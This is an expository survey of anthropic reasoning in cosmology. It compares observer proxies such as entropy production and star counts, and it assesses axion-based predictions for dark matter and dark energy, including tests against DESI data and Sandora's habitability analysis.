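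Starkman and Trotta propose counting the maximum number of observations that could ever be made. They imagine an observer who gathers all the energy within reach and saves it until space has cooled as far as it can, when each observation takes the least energy. A smaller Λ puts more energy within reach and lets space get colder. With this weighting, the chance of finding a Λ at least as large as ours is only about 10⁻⁵. They claim only that their proxy is no worse than galaxies, and they conclude that anthropic reasoning cannot explain Λ.

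Their figure depends heavily on the smallest Λ that exists. For small Λ the weight is proportional to 1/Λ, so with a flat prior each factor-of-ten range of Λ is equally probable. Starkman and Trotta assume that the values extend down to 10⁻³⁷⁷ times ours. If the smallest were 10⁻¹⁰ times ours, the chance would rise to about 3 × 10⁻⁴. The number of observations that could be made in principle also seems a poor guide to the number actually made. Still, the example shows that the choice of proxy can determine the result, and that a mathematically clear proxy is not necessarily realistic.

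Bousso and colleagues proposed a different proxy, entropy production, which they hoped would work in any universe. The table compares it with the other candidates.

| Candidate | Free of Earth's biology? | Calculable from parameters? | Right for our own case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical network capable of Darwinian evolution | Mostly, but it requires chemistry | No | It includes us, but also bacteria, which measure nothing |
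| Being able to measure Λ | Yes | No | Yes |
| Number of galaxies, stars or baryons | No, it assumes matter and structures like ours | Yes, in universes similar to ours | Stars give roughly the right place, but the number of observers per star is unknown |
| Entropy produced by matter | Yes, beyond the need for free energy | Yes, where physicists know the main processes | Right place and roughly the right time, if the count omits horizons and the early universe |

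### The causal entropic principle

Entropy is a measure of disorder, and for ordinary heat radiation it is roughly the number of photons. Any process that builds or maintains a complex structure uses free energy and gives off waste heat, which raises the entropy of the surroundings. The causal entropic principle adds the assumption that the number of observations in a universe is proportional, on average, to the entropy its matter produces.

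The count covers only a region called the causal diamond. The diamond starts from a point just after inflation (a burst of very rapid early expansion), when hot matter first filled space. It contains every event that a signal from that point could reach and that could send a signal to a single observer's path, however late the signal arrives. It is smaller than the causal patch, which has no such starting point. Radiation that enters the diamond from outside, such as the radiation left over from the Big Bang, isn't counted because it wasn't produced there. Bousso and colleagues also exclude the entropy of black holes and of the cosmic horizon, the boundary beyond which events can never affect us.

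Dividing the energy a process releases by the temperature at which that energy is finally radiated gives an estimate of the entropy it produces. About 10% of baryons end up in stars and about 10% of those undergo fusion, releasing 7 MeV each, so stars release about 70 keV for every baryon in the universe. Dust between the stars absorbs more than half of this light and re-emits it as infrared photons of about 0.02 eV. Each photon of visible light becomes 100 or more infrared photons, and the total is about a million units of entropy per baryon.

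Other sources produce less entropy than starlit dust. Matter falling toward the giant black holes at the centers of galaxies releases at most about a sixth as much energy as stars do, and dust radiates that energy at the same temperature. Exploding stars contribute less than a tenth as much entropy as starlit dust, and gas that cools as galaxies form contributes less than a hundredth.

The weight of a universe is then

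ΔS(Λ) = ∫ V(t) s(t) dt,

where V(t) measures how much of the universe's matter is inside the diamond at time t, expressed as a volume that expands along with space, and s(t) is the rate of entropy production per unit of that volume. As *Predictions of the causal entropic principle for environmental conditions of the universe* (2007) explains, V comes from cosmology and s from astrophysics. For values of Λ near ours, V changes a lot with Λ and s hardly changes.

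If s were constant, the principle would favor no particular size of Λ. The diamond's greatest volume and its duration are each proportional to 1/√Λ, so ΔS would be proportional to 1/Λ. Under a flat prior, the probability that Λ falls within a given power of ten increases in proportion to Λ. Weighting by ΔS would cancel that increase and make each power of ten equally probable.

In reality s rises and falls with star formation, which favors a particular value of Λ. In our universe the diamond contains the most matter 3.9 billion years after the Big Bang. With a much larger Λ, it would be nearly empty before most stars had formed. With a much smaller Λ, it would capture slightly more entropy, but not enough to make up for the rarity of such universes. The preferred Λ therefore makes the diamond contain the most matter when entropy production peaks. Bousso and colleagues used two histories of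 star formation, in which entropy production peaks at 2.3 and 3.3 billion years. Matching the diamond's peak to these times gives values of Λ that are 2.9 and 1.4 times ours, respectively.

For one history, their full calculation gives a median of 4.5 times our value, with about two-thirds of observers expected to fall between 0.3 and 46 times our value. For the other, the median is 1.7 times our value and the range is 0.2 to 11 times. Our Λ is well inside both ranges, but they are wide enough to include many other values. The calculation covers only positive values, and a preliminary analysis suggested that the principle somewhat favors negative ones.

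This agreement is weak evidence that entropy is a good proxy, because it comes mostly from the diamond. Bousso and colleagues acknowledge that they could have kept the diamond and counted observers in a more traditional way without significantly changing the result. *The Entropic Landscape* (Bousso and Harnik, 2010) shows that the diamond alone predicts a relation between Λ and the time t at which observers live. If Λ is much smaller than 1/t², in units where the basic constants of physics equal one, it has no effect by time t, and larger values are more common. If Λ is much larger than 1/t², expansion has already removed almost all matter from the diamond. So observers of any kind should usually find Λ ≈ 1/t². We live about 10⁶¹ units of time after the Big Bang, which gives Λ ≈ 10⁻¹²², and the measured value is 3.7 × 10⁻¹²².

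That prediction meets the first demand better than any definition, since it requires no assumptions about observers except when they live. But it takes t from our own experience instead of deriving it, and it depends on the diamond and the flat prior.

Our location is the better evidence for using entropy to count observers. In our universe, most of the entropy that Bousso and Harnik count comes from dust near stars, in galaxies, during the few billion years when stars are most active. A typical observer should therefore live near a star in a galaxy at around that time, as we do. A universe otherwise like ours would produce about 100 times less entropy without complex molecules, because it would have no dust, and even less without stars or galaxies. The principle thus favors several conditions that physicists usually have to assume.

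Bousso and Harnik also use it to predict the radiation that typical observers should see. A given amount of energy makes more photons, and so more entropy, if each photon has a longer wavelength. Beyond a certain wavelength, the photons no longer fit in the diamond without overlapping, and lengthening them further doesn't increase the entropy. The wavelength that produces the most entropy depends only on Λ, and for our value it is about 0.1 millimeters. Galactic dust glows at about 0.3 millimeters. This is an impressive match for such a general argument, although astronomers had observed the glow before anyone made the prediction.

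The principle is less useful for other parameters. Schellekens thinks we can learn little from it about the finer details of the standard model. For example, a small change in a quark mass might prevent complex chemistry but leave starlight almost the same.

### Black holes and entropy that life does not use

Maor, Kephart and colleagues (2008) argue in *Replacing Anthropy with entropy* that the principle succeeds only because it ignores most of the entropy in the universe. They estimate that growing black holes produce about 10⁹⁰ units of entropy per year in the observable universe, compared with a few times 10⁷⁵ from stars and dust. Izaurieta, Quinzacara and Valdivia (2026) calculated in *How greedy is the Universe?* that, ever since the first black holes formed, they have produced 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ times as much entropy as all forms of radiation.

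A colder object gains more entropy from the same energy, which is why black holes produce more entropy than dust, and dust more than stars. Dust is at about 35 K, while a black hole of 100 million solar masses is at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ K. When star formation was near its peak, black holes absorbed slightly less energy than stars radiated, so the difference in entropy comes almost entirely from temperature. The cosmic horizon has about 10¹⁸ times the entropy of all black holes, so if it counts too, the expansion of space produces the most entropy. The rule about what to include therefore determines whether typical observers should live near stars, near black holes or nowhere in particular.

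Bousso and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that the entropy of a horizon has no obvious connection with observers. Bousso and Harnik add that horizons lie on or just outside the boundary of the region the diamond is meant to describe. Both points are reasonable, but someone who knew nothing about life on Earth would have less reason to count a dust grain's entropy but not a black hole's.

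The choice may matter little for Λ itself. Bousso and colleagues expected black holes to give a similar value, because black holes also grew fastest a few billion years after the Big Bang. The new history supports this, as Izaurieta and colleagues find that entropy production by black holes peaked at a redshift of about 1.2, some 5 billion years after the Big Bang. Matching the diamond to that time gives a Λ of about 0.6 times ours. This estimate ignores the larger black holes that could form if Λ were smaller, which would lower the preferred value.

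The location of observers is a more serious problem. If black holes counted, observers should be most common near the largest ones. The black hole at the center of our galaxy has a few million solar masses, while the largest have billions. Maor, Kephart and colleagues estimate that our chance of living in a galaxy with such a small black hole would be about one in a million.

They also describe sources of entropy that the horizon rule does not exclude. When two black holes merge, up to about a tenth of their mass escapes as gravitational waves, and they estimate that mergers also produce 10⁹⁰ units of entropy per year. The estimate seems far too high, because it treats every quantum of the waves as separate. Bousso and Harnik point out that N quanta sharing one state have an entropy of only about the logarithm of N, and gravitational waves from a merger are much closer to that case than to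 heat radiation.

Dark matter is a stronger example. If its particles eventually annihilate one another, they could release fast electrons that give off huge numbers of low-energy photons in magnetic fields. Maor, Kephart and colleagues estimate that this would produce about 3 × 10⁸² units of entropy from each large cluster of galaxies, as much as all the stars in the diamond produce in 10 million years. The diamond contains about a million clusters. In our universe, most of the annihilation would happen after the diamond has emptied, so it doesn't affect the prediction for Λ. In a universe with denser dark matter or a smaller Λ, annihilation could produce more entropy than starlight, and the principle would then imply that observers are most common where dark matter annihilates.

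Most of the entropy the principle does count has no connection with life either. Removing all the dust from the solar system would reduce the entropy produced there but would hardly affect life on Earth. The 100-fold advantage of universes with complex molecules comes from dust's effect on starlight, not from the chemistry of cells. Dust may still be a useful sign that a universe has the ingredients for planets and organisms, but nobody has shown that this holds in universes with other particles and forces.

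The proxy also depends on the measure. According to *Predictions from Star Formation in the Multiverse* (2009), most of the entropy in a causal patch comes from the hot matter that filled space at the end of inflation, and this entropy is "evidently not a good proxy for observers." For the causal patch measure, the paper therefore counts only entropy from dust heated by stars. This restriction gives sensible results in universes like ours, but it brings back the assumption that observers need stars.

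### From galaxies to scientists

Gleiser's objection is that none of these proxies gets as far as observers. He breaks the path to complex life into four sets of conditions and multiplies the fraction of cases that pass each one, as the astronomer Frank Drake did in the 1960s to estimate the number of civilizations in our galaxy:

F = f_cosmic × f_astrophysical × f_planetary × f_complex life.

| Conditions | Examples |
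|---|---|
| Cosmic | A small Λ, more matter than antimatter, early fluctuations that can grow into galaxies, particle masses that allow nuclei |
| Astrophysical | Galaxies of at least 10⁹ solar masses, which can keep about 30% or more of their heavy elements; stars of suitable brightness and lifetime, about a fifth of ordinary stars |
| Planetary | Liquid water, the main elements of life, and probably volcanoes |
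| Complex life | Oxygen in the air, a protective magnetic field, a stable climate, perhaps a large moon |

Intelligence would be a fifth link, and Gleiser doesn't try to estimate it. Life on Earth seems to have begun within a few hundred million years of the last great asteroid bombardment, but it then remained single-celled for about 2.5 billion years. Dinosaurs lived for 150 million years without evolving the intelligence needed for science. Physicists' criteria cover only the cosmic conditions and some of the astrophysical ones, so Gleiser suggests calling the anthropic principle the "prebiotic principle."

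He is right that a universe could meet all the usual criteria and contain no observers. But an anthropic prediction depends only on the relative numbers of observers, so whatever the criteria leave out matters only if it differs between universes. Suppose universe A has ten times as many stars as universe B. If one star in a trillion has observers in both, counting stars gives the correct ratio of observers. If the fraction is one in a trillion in A and one in ten billion in B, then B has ten times as many observers, and the ratio from counting stars is wrong by a factor of 100.

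When only Λ varies, the later fractions may well be similar, as Martel and colleagues argued. Gleiser's objection is much stronger when particle masses or forces vary. These can affect the chemistry of cells, the radioactive heat that drives volcanoes and the brightness of stars. No one knows how much each of them changes the chance that intelligence evolves. Gleiser's own list doesn't solve the problem, because he deliberately considers only life based on carbon and water, so his later links don't meet the first demand.

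### If most life is unlike ours

Maor, Krauss and Starkman calculated what happens to the prediction for Λ if there are other kinds of intelligent life. They call life "us" only if it is so similar to ours that we can say what it needs. Let α be the share of intelligent life that resembles us in this way, β the chance that such life finds a small Λ, and γ the chance that the rest does. The overall chance is

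P = αβ + (1 − α)γ.

They call Λ "small" if its magnitude is within 100 times the present critical density, which is roughly the total density of our universe today. They set β = 1 because this range is so wide and their definition of "us" is so narrow. The table shows the chance that a random intelligent observer finds a small Λ.

| Share of life like ours (α) | γ = 0 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
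| 1% | 1% | 11% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 100% |
| 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

Unfamiliar life hardly affects the result if nearly all life is like ours, but if only 1% is, the result depends almost entirely on γ. A small Λ is then certain if every other kind of life needs one, and very unlikely if no other kind occurs where Λ is small.

γ can be near zero even if life can exist at a small Λ, as long as it can also exist over a much wider range. With a flat prior up to the Planck scale, life that was completely unaffected by Λ would find a small one in only about one in 10¹²¹ cases. No observer can be completely unaffected, because a larger Λ brings the cosmic horizon closer. With a Λ 10⁶⁰ times ours, the horizon would be less than a fifth of a millimeter away. But even life that tolerated only a small part of the range up to the Planck scale would usually find a Λ far above ours.

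The three numbers also depend on one another. If unfamiliar observers can exist in universes with a much larger Λ, then under a flat prior far more universes can contain them, which lowers both α and γ unless the number of observers per universe drops sharply. Calculating α and γ therefore requires the count of observers that physicists don't have.

Maor, Krauss and Starkman conclude that the chance of a small Λ is very low over most possible values of α and γ. This conclusion depends on treating every power of ten as equally plausible for both numbers, which makes most of the possible values tiny. The chance exceeds 9% whenever α or γ is greater than 0.09. If each were equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, at least one would exceed 0.09 more than 99% of the time. No evidence supports either assumption, so the calculation shows that the prediction depends on unfamiliar life, but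 not that the prediction is wrong.

They compare our position to that of a scientist who lived in an isolated mountain village in New Guinea a thousand years ago. Seeing only steep jungle in every direction, she might conclude that people can live only in her valley. The comparison is a good warning against assuming that α = 1, but it gives no reason to think that α is small.

### Counting only observers like us

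One way to avoid the problem is to leave out unfamiliar life, which Bousso and Harnik consider perfectly sensible. If our Λ were very unusual even among the values seen by observers in galaxies like ours, that would count against a multiverse theory regardless of who lives elsewhere. The studies that count stars in simulated universes are tests of this kind, and they don't need a value for α.

Bousso and Harnik state the drawback: "What we condition on, we cannot predict." A theory tested only on observers in galaxies cannot explain why we live in a galaxy. Maor, Krauss and Starkman give an extreme example by taking the existence of their own paper as given. A small Λ is then almost certain, because the paper discusses the small value that astronomers measured, but nobody would accept this as an explanation of Λ.

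Most real choices lie in between. Requiring a galaxy of 10¹² solar masses brings the predicted Λ closer to the observed value than requiring one of 10⁷, but it also assumes a galaxy the size of ours. Bousso and Harnik recommend starting with a narrow class of observers and widening it if the theory passes, because the theory then has more to predict and a greater chance of failing. In the example with α = 0.01 and γ = 0, a theory could pass easily when tested on observers like us and still give a random intelligent observer only a 1% chance of finding a small Λ.

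## Two axion proposals that observations could contradict

Physicists have to guess how often each value of Λ occurs across universes, but they may be able to calculate how often each density of dark matter occurs. If dark matter consists of particles called axions, its density in each region depends on an angle that was set at random very early on. Two recent proposals use axions to make anthropic predictions that observations could contradict, one about dark matter and the other about dark energy.

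### The axion and its starting angle

Physicists proposed the axion to solve a puzzle about the strong force. The theory of the force contains an angle, θ, which could have any value from 0 to 360 degrees. Most values would give the neutron a slight separation of positive and negative charge. Experimenters have looked for this separation and found none, so θ must be smaller than about 10⁻⁸ radians, according to Wilczek in *A Model of Anthropic Reasoning, Addressing the Dark to Ordinary Matter Coincidence*. Anthropic reasoning can't explain such a small value, because a far larger θ would apparently do life no serious harm, as Tegmark, Aguirre and colleagues (2005) point out in *Dimensionless constants, cosmology and other dark matters*.

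Roberto Peccei and Helen Quinn suggested that θ is a field that can change with time. Its energy is proportional to 1 − cos θ, which is lowest at θ = 0, so the field tends to settle there. Axions are the particles of this field.

At first the rapid expansion of the universe acts like friction and holds the field at its starting angle, θ₀. Once the expansion has slowed enough, the field swings back and forth around zero like a pendulum. The energy of the swing thins out as space expands, exactly as the energy of slow-moving matter does, and it would behave as dark matter. A wider starting angle gives a larger swing and more dark matter. In Wilczek's approximate formula, the ratio of axions to ordinary matter is

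r ≈ 12 (f / 10¹² GeV) sin²(θ₀/2),

where f is the decay constant, an energy that controls the axion's properties. A larger f makes this axion lighter and its interactions weaker.

The starting angle varied from one small patch of the early universe to the next. If inflation did not stretch these patches afterward, the part of the universe we can see contains a huge number of them. Only the average angle then matters, and the observed amount of dark matter requires f to be near 10¹² GeV. If inflation did stretch them, our patch grew larger than everything we can see. The angle is then the same throughout our region and different in distant ones, and f can be much larger if θ₀ happens to be small here. With f = 10¹⁶ GeV, close to the energy at which the forces may unify, our θ₀ would be about 0.8 degrees, and only about 0.5% of regions would have an angle that small.

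All starting angles are equally likely, and for small angles the density is proportional to θ₀², so the prior for r is proportional to 1/√r. Tegmark and colleagues stress that this result has no adjustable numbers and requires only that the field's energy be parabolic near its minimum. This prior is much better founded than the flat prior for Λ, which rests on an argument about ignorance. But it assumes that f is large, that inflation came after the angle was set, and that axions exist, though nobody has detected one.

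### Predicting the amount of dark matter

With f = 10¹⁶ GeV, a typical region would have about 60,000 times as much dark matter as ordinary matter, while ours has about five times as much. Andrei Linde was the first to propose an anthropic explanation for the difference. According to Tegmark and colleagues, he argued that a large f and a small θ₀ would be reasonable if observers could not live in very dense galaxies.

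Wilczek took the number of observers to be proportional to the density of ordinary matter when the universe reaches a given age. At that age the total density of matter is nearly the same in every region, so regions with more dark matter have less ordinary matter, in proportion to 1/(1 + r). With this weighting, half of all observers find r below 1, and about 20% find it between 2 and 10. These fractions hardly change when f is raised from ten times the conventional value to a million times.

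Tegmark and colleagues used a more detailed proxy, the number of stable solar systems. They varied the density of dark matter, the size of the primordial fluctuations and Λ, because none of these affects the chemistry of life. Galaxies form late or not at all if there is too little dark matter, and if there is too much, ordinary matter is so diluted that gas has trouble cooling into stars. They concluded that the distribution is "arguably peaked near the observed dark matter density."

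Freivogel (2008), in *Anthropic Explanation of the Dark Matter Abundance*, found the conventional count less convincing. If each unit of ordinary matter produces the same number of observers whenever r is between 2.5 and 100, only 8% of observers find less dark matter than we do. Freivogel instead counted only the observers inside the causal patch, which raises the share to 30%. The total matter in the patch when Λ comes to dominate depends only on Λ, so the ordinary matter in it is again proportional to 1/(1 + r).

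The upper limit of 100 is disputed. Hellerman and Walcher (2005), in *Dark Matter and The Anthropic Principle*, found the anthropic constraint too loose to select a small starting angle. Freivogel cites their work for the possibility that observers could form at values of r up to about 100,000. The table uses the 1/√r prior and shows how the result depends on these choices. The second and third rows apply the conventional count to other ranges.

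| How observers are counted | Range of r with observers | Share who find less dark matter than we do |
|---|---|---|
| Per unit of ordinary matter | 2.5 to 100 | 8% |
| Per unit of ordinary matter | 2.5 to 100,000 | 0.2% |
| Per unit of ordinary matter | 1 to 100 | 14% |
| In the causal patch | 2.5 to 100 | 30% |
| In the causal patch | 2.5 and above, no upper limit | 25% |
| In the causal patch | 1 to 100 | 53% |

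So a reliable prior doesn't remove the other difficulties. Most of the studies of star formation and Λ count observers per unit of ordinary matter, which makes our ratio of dark matter to ordinary matter somewhat or very unusual. If we count observers in the causal patch instead, our ratio is typical and the disputed upper limit hardly matters. Freivogel acknowledges that this may not persuade skeptics, because the predicted distribution is broad and astronomers had already measured the ratio.

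### Many axions

String theory suggests that there could be tens or hundreds of kinds of axion, most of them unrelated to the strong force. *Axiverse Lampposts* (Baryakhtar, Cyncynates and Henry, 2026) extends Freivogel's calculation to this case. If every kind would normally produce too much dark matter, all the starting angles have to be small. The share of observers who find no more dark matter than we do is 30% for one kind of axion, 16% for two, 6% for three and 2% for four. Each further kind multiplies the share by roughly 0.22, so with ten kinds it is about five in a million.

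An anthropic theory with many such axions would therefore fail on the measured amount of dark matter alone. Baryakhtar and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. First, if inflation happened at low energy and lasted long enough, the heavier axion fields would have settled near their minimum before it ended, and their starting angles would be small without any selection. Second, axions that mix with one another have less room to swing. In three sets of simulations with 200 kinds of axion, the share was 25%, 35% and 99%. But they chose the energy of inflation in each set to give a reasonable probability, so these figures show only that many axions can be compatible with our universe. The prior for the starting angle is also flat only if inflation happened at high enough energy.

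When several kinds of axion are relevant, they should make up comparable shares of the dark matter. Baryakhtar and colleagues therefore advise experimenters to search for signals of the strong-force axion that are somewhat weaker than it would produce if it made up all of the dark matter.

### Kaloper and Westphal's test

In *Falsifying Anthropics*, Kaloper and Westphal (2024) describe a four-step sequence of discoveries that they think would refute an anthropic prediction. The axion involved is an extremely light one of the kind string theory suggests, rather than the one that solves the strong-force puzzle.

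1. **A satellite finds signs that inflation happened at high energy.** Such inflation would have produced gravitational waves, which leave a faint pattern in the radiation left over from the Big Bang. The planned satellite LiteBIRD could detect them if they are about a thousandth as strong as the density fluctuations. During inflation, quantum fluctuations push any very light field back and forth at random. With enough time, these pushes would carry this axion field around its full circle many times, so every starting angle becomes equally likely.

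2. **Black holes reveal a light axion.** A spinning black hole can lose rotation to a cloud of light particles around it, a process called superradiance. It depends only on gravity, so it would occur even if the axions had no other interaction with ordinary matter. It works best when the particle's mass suits the size of the black hole. Kaloper and Westphal estimate that black holes below about 10 million solar masses would reveal axions heavier than 10⁻¹⁹ eV. Instabilities in the cloud could show whether f is near 10¹⁶ GeV.

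3. **Anthropic reasoning implies that this axion is the dark matter.** With that f and a mass of 10⁻¹⁹ eV, a typical starting angle gives about the amount of dark matter we observe. A heavier axion typically gives too much. Our region must then have an unusually small angle, and the anthropic explanation is that observers could not exist in typical regions. The angle should be only as small as observers require, so the axion should supply all of the dark matter.

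4. **Experiments find that the dark matter is something else.** The axion's density would then be far below what observers require, and our region would be very atypical even among those with observers.

The test is unlikely to be completed soon. LiteBIRD will not launch before the 2030s, and Kaloper and Westphal give no dates for the other observations. The second step requires an axion in the right range to exist, and the fourth depends on what dark matter is.

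The third step is weaker than it looks. The axion's final density grows only as the square root of its mass, because a heavier field starts swinging earlier and its energy has longer to thin out. An axion of 10⁻¹⁷ eV would give a typical region only ten times our amount of dark matter. If observers can exist with up to 20 times our amount, roughly the limit that Freivogel adopted, the axion has to be heavier than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ eV before typical regions become uninhabitable, and far heavier if Hellerman and Walcher are right. Anthropic reasoning also limits only the total amount of dark matter, and doesn't require one particle to supply all of it. Tegmark and colleagues expected that if experimenters found another particle that contributes to dark matter, axions would supply a comparable amount.

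The fourth step also needs a number. Suppose all starting angles are equally likely, but only those that produce no more axion dark matter than the total dark matter we observe are allowed. The axion density is proportional to the square of the angle, so the chance that axions supply less than 1% of that total is 10%. Finding so few axions would therefore be weak evidence against the proposal. If observers can exist with up to 20 times as much dark matter, the chance is about 2%. The proposal would fail at the 5% level only if axions supplied less than 0.25% of the dark matter in the first case, or less than 5% in the second. Experimenters would have to show that the other particle exists and supplies nearly all of the dark matter.

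### What a failure would refute

A defender of anthropic reasoning could blame several other assumptions, including that inflation lasted long enough to randomize the angle. A formula in Baryakhtar and colleagues implies that random pushes at the highest plausible energy would randomize it only if inflation enlarged space by a factor of e about a million times. Observations require only about 60 such enlargements. Kaloper and Westphal assume a multiverse with a long earlier history of rapid expansion, which could supply the rest. Some unknown process during inflation could also have pushed the field toward zero.

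Existing measurements pose a more immediate problem. The random pushes during inflation would also have left the angle slightly different from place to place, so the ratio of axions to ordinary matter would vary across the sky. If inflation happened at the energy that LiteBIRD could detect, and axions with f near 10¹⁶ GeV made up all of the dark matter, that variation would be more than ten times what observations of the leftover radiation allow. In 2005, Tegmark and colleagues used this to make the opposite prediction, that satellites should find no gravitational waves from inflation if dark matter consists of axions in the simplest models.

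The first two discoveries might therefore make the fourth unnecessary. Combined with existing measurements, they would imply, before any detector found another particle, that the axion supplies only a small part of the dark matter. Kaloper and Westphal mention this problem in a footnote and answer that slightly more complicated models avoid it. That is true, but their test rests on the simplest assumptions, and if defenders may add complications to avoid this problem, they can also add them to avoid others.

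They reply more generally that it would be extremely hard to hide such departures from all other observations. But as Weinstein says of any anthropic test, the four discoveries would refute only a combination of assumptions that includes typicality. The anthropic explanation of Λ would be little affected, since it doesn't depend on axions. The proposal does show that an anthropic prediction can conflict with an observation, even if several repairs remain possible.

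### Huang's model of dark energy

The second proposal uses a much lighter axion, with a mass of around 10⁻³³ eV. A field that light has barely started to move, so its energy still acts much like a positive Λ. *Falsifiable anthropic model from the string landscape* (Huang 2026) combines this axion with a negative Λ. The dark energy we observe is the sum of the two, which is positive for now because the axion contributes more. The model therefore doesn't need the disputed string vacua with positive Λ. As the field rolls down, its energy falls until the negative Λ outweighs it, and every universe in the model eventually collapses.

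Three quantities vary between universes, and everything else stays as it is in ours:

- Λ is equally likely to take any value from zero down to a huge negative limit.
- The field is equally likely to start anywhere between the top and the bottom of its energy curve.
- The axion's mass is equally likely to fall in any power of ten, over a range of 60 powers of ten.

Huang fixes f at about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ GeV and weights each universe by how long observers could exist in it, arguing that the number of observers isn't well defined even in our own universe. This period begins when clumps of matter large enough to make a galaxy like the Milky Way have typically collapsed, according to the same threshold of 1.69 used to calculate Weinberg's bound. It ends when the combined energy of Λ and the field's position on its curve falls below zero, and it typically lasts a few tens of billions of years. Huang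 then picks a random moment within the period and calculates what share of the total density is matter.

That share is between 0.1 and 0.9 in 43% of cases, and in our universe it is about 0.3. The figure is 39% if the prior makes all masses equally likely, rather than giving each power of ten in mass the same probability. It ranges from 31% to 48% if the window closes at other moments, such as when expansion stops or just before the final collapse. If the window stays open until just before the collapse, 69% of random moments have positive dark energy and 46% fall while the universe is still expanding.

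The weighting works because it limits the axion's mass from above and below. A heavy axion rolls down too quickly, leaving little time for observers, while a light one has too little energy to outweigh most values of the negative Λ. The likely masses are within about a factor of ten of the mass at which the field would begin to roll today.

Most of the 43% comes from the limited lifetime of these universes. If dark energy were constant, the matter share in our universe would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 between about 4 and 21 billion years after the Big Bang. Those 17 billion years are about four-tenths of a 40-billion-year window. With a constant positive Λ, galaxies could hold observers for a trillion years or more, and the same 17 billion years would be less than 2% of the total. The model therefore explains why matter and dark energy should have similar densities now, but only if weighting by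 time is right. That weighting treats a universe with few galaxies the same as one with many. Huang claims only that it leads to predictions that can fail, not that it is better than the alternatives.

### A related model

Murai and Takahashi (2025), in *Why w ≠ -1?*, had already studied the same combination of a negative Λ and a light axion, with the same kinds of prior. They considered only universes in which observers see the expansion accelerating when matter has thinned to its present density. They also limited the total dark energy to 2,306 times its value in our universe, a figure from the star-formation study by Sorini and colleagues.

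If f has the same value as in Huang's model, the most likely axion mass is about 49 times the mass at which the field would begin to roll today. The predicted amount of dark energy then spreads across the whole allowed range, so the small amount we observe remains unexplained. If f is ten times smaller, the typical predicted amount is close to the one we observe.

Huang objects that the predicted mass is larger than recent data favor, and that requiring acceleration at the present density of matter assumes the coincidence instead of explaining it. The second objection is fair when the goal is to explain the coincidence. But to predict how dark energy changes, Huang keeps only universes with a matter share near 0.315 and accelerating expansion, so both models rely on similar assumptions for that prediction.

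### Whether dark energy is changing

Physicists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A constant Λ always has w = −1. If the energy density falls as space expands, w is above −1; if it grows, w is below −1. Murai and Takahashi predict that w today probably differs from −1 by something like 0.1, although values close to −1 are the most likely. Huang predicts that w stays near −1 while expansion holds the field in place, then rises faster than it would for a slowly rolling field.

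The main evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. Its second data release, combined with data on supernovae and the radiation left over from the Big Bang, favors dark energy that changes. The strength of the evidence depends on which supernovae are used. After one supernova team recalibrated its data, the significance with that sample was only 3.2σ. If dark energy is constant, a deviation of 3σ or more has about a 1 in 370 chance of occurring. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Study of dynamical dark energy*, tried three supernova samples and five formulas for w, and found a significance between 2.1σ and 3.7σ. Physicists usually require 5σ to call something a discovery.

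Huang fitted four models of dark energy to the DESI data, the recalibrated supernovae and the cosmic microwave background. A closer fit lowers the score in the table and extra parameters raise it, so a lower score is better.

| Description of dark energy | Extra parameters | Score relative to a constant Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant Λ | 0 | 0 |
| Field that rolls slowly | 1 | +0.1 |
| Field whose roll speeds up, as Huang's model favors | 2 | −3 |
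| w changes steadily and may cross −1 | 2 | −8.2 |

The speeding-up field fits the data slightly better than a constant Λ, which Huang describes as weak evidence. The last description fits better still. In that fit, w was below −1 in the past and rose above it at a redshift of about 0.4, roughly 4 billion years ago. Wang and colleagues also find that models with such a crossing fit the data better. Huang's model can't reproduce the crossing, because an ordinary field like the axion, whatever its mass or starting point, always has w of −1 or more while the total dark energy is positive.

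Huang replies that a crossing would require exotic physics, such as fields with negative kinetic energy or changes to gravity. That is a reason to want stronger evidence of a crossing, but it doesn't improve the model's fit. If better data confirm that w was once below −1, no universe in the model matches ours, and the model is wrong however observers are counted. Finding that Λ is constant would be less decisive, because a field that starts close enough to the top of its energy curve looks constant for a long time, and a defender of the model could say that ours started there.

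## Testing the multiverse by finding out where life can exist

Huang weights each universe by how long it could hold observers, which avoids having to count them. McCullen Sandora, a physicist at the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science, instead tries to predict what observers need. In most anthropic arguments, physicists assume certain requirements for life and then check whether our parameter values are typical. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability*, a series of papers that Sandora began in 2019, assumes that we are typical observers in a multiverse and works out which requirements would make our values probable. Astronomers and biologists can then find out whether life has those requirements.

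For example, suppose the chance of intelligent life around a star were proportional to the star's lifetime. Most observers would then live in universes whose stars last much longer than ours. Since we don't, a multiverse theory implies that lifetime can't matter that much. If astronomers found life mainly around long-lived stars, that would count against the theory.

### From constants to probabilities

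Sandora uses the formula from the first section, P(x) ∝ p(x) × N(x), but lets several constants vary together. The 2019 paper varies only α, β and γ, and later papers add the others.

| Constant | What it measures | Assumed prior |
|---|---|---|
| α | Strength of electromagnetism | Flat |
| β | Electron mass divided by proton mass | Every power of ten equally likely |
| γ | Proton mass divided by the Planck mass, which sets the strength of gravity | Every power of ten equally likely |
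| δ_u, δ_d | Up and down quark masses divided by proton mass | Every power of ten equally likely |
| κ | Density of galaxies | Depends on the theories of dark matter and baryogenesis |

The prior for γ has a physical basis. The proton's mass depends exponentially on the strength of the strong force at high energies, so if all strengths are equally likely, then every power of ten in γ is about equally likely.

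The tenth paper in the series, from September 2025, splits the number of observers into three factors:

observers per universe = (protons per universe) × (stars per proton) × (observers per star).

The number of protons depends on the measure, and Sandora uses the scale-factor measure. The number of stars per proton is the share of protons that end up in stars, divided by the average number of protons in a star. The number of observers per star is the factor that depends on what life needs, and Sandora recalculates it for each proposed condition.

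For each constant, Sandora then calculates the share of observers who would find a value at least as high as ours and the share who would find one at least as low, and reports the smaller share, which can't exceed 0.5. A condition is compatible with the multiverse only if none of these reported shares is very small.

The simplest condition is that every star is equally likely to produce observers. The number of protons in a typical star is proportional to 1/γ³, so stronger gravity divides the same matter into more and smaller stars, and the number of stars per proton grows as γ³. Multiplying by the prior, 1/γ, gives a distribution proportional to γ². Sandora estimates that γ could be about 134 times larger before even the smallest stars burned out too soon for complex life to evolve. The share of observers who find a γ as small as ours is then

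(1/134)³ ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻⁷.

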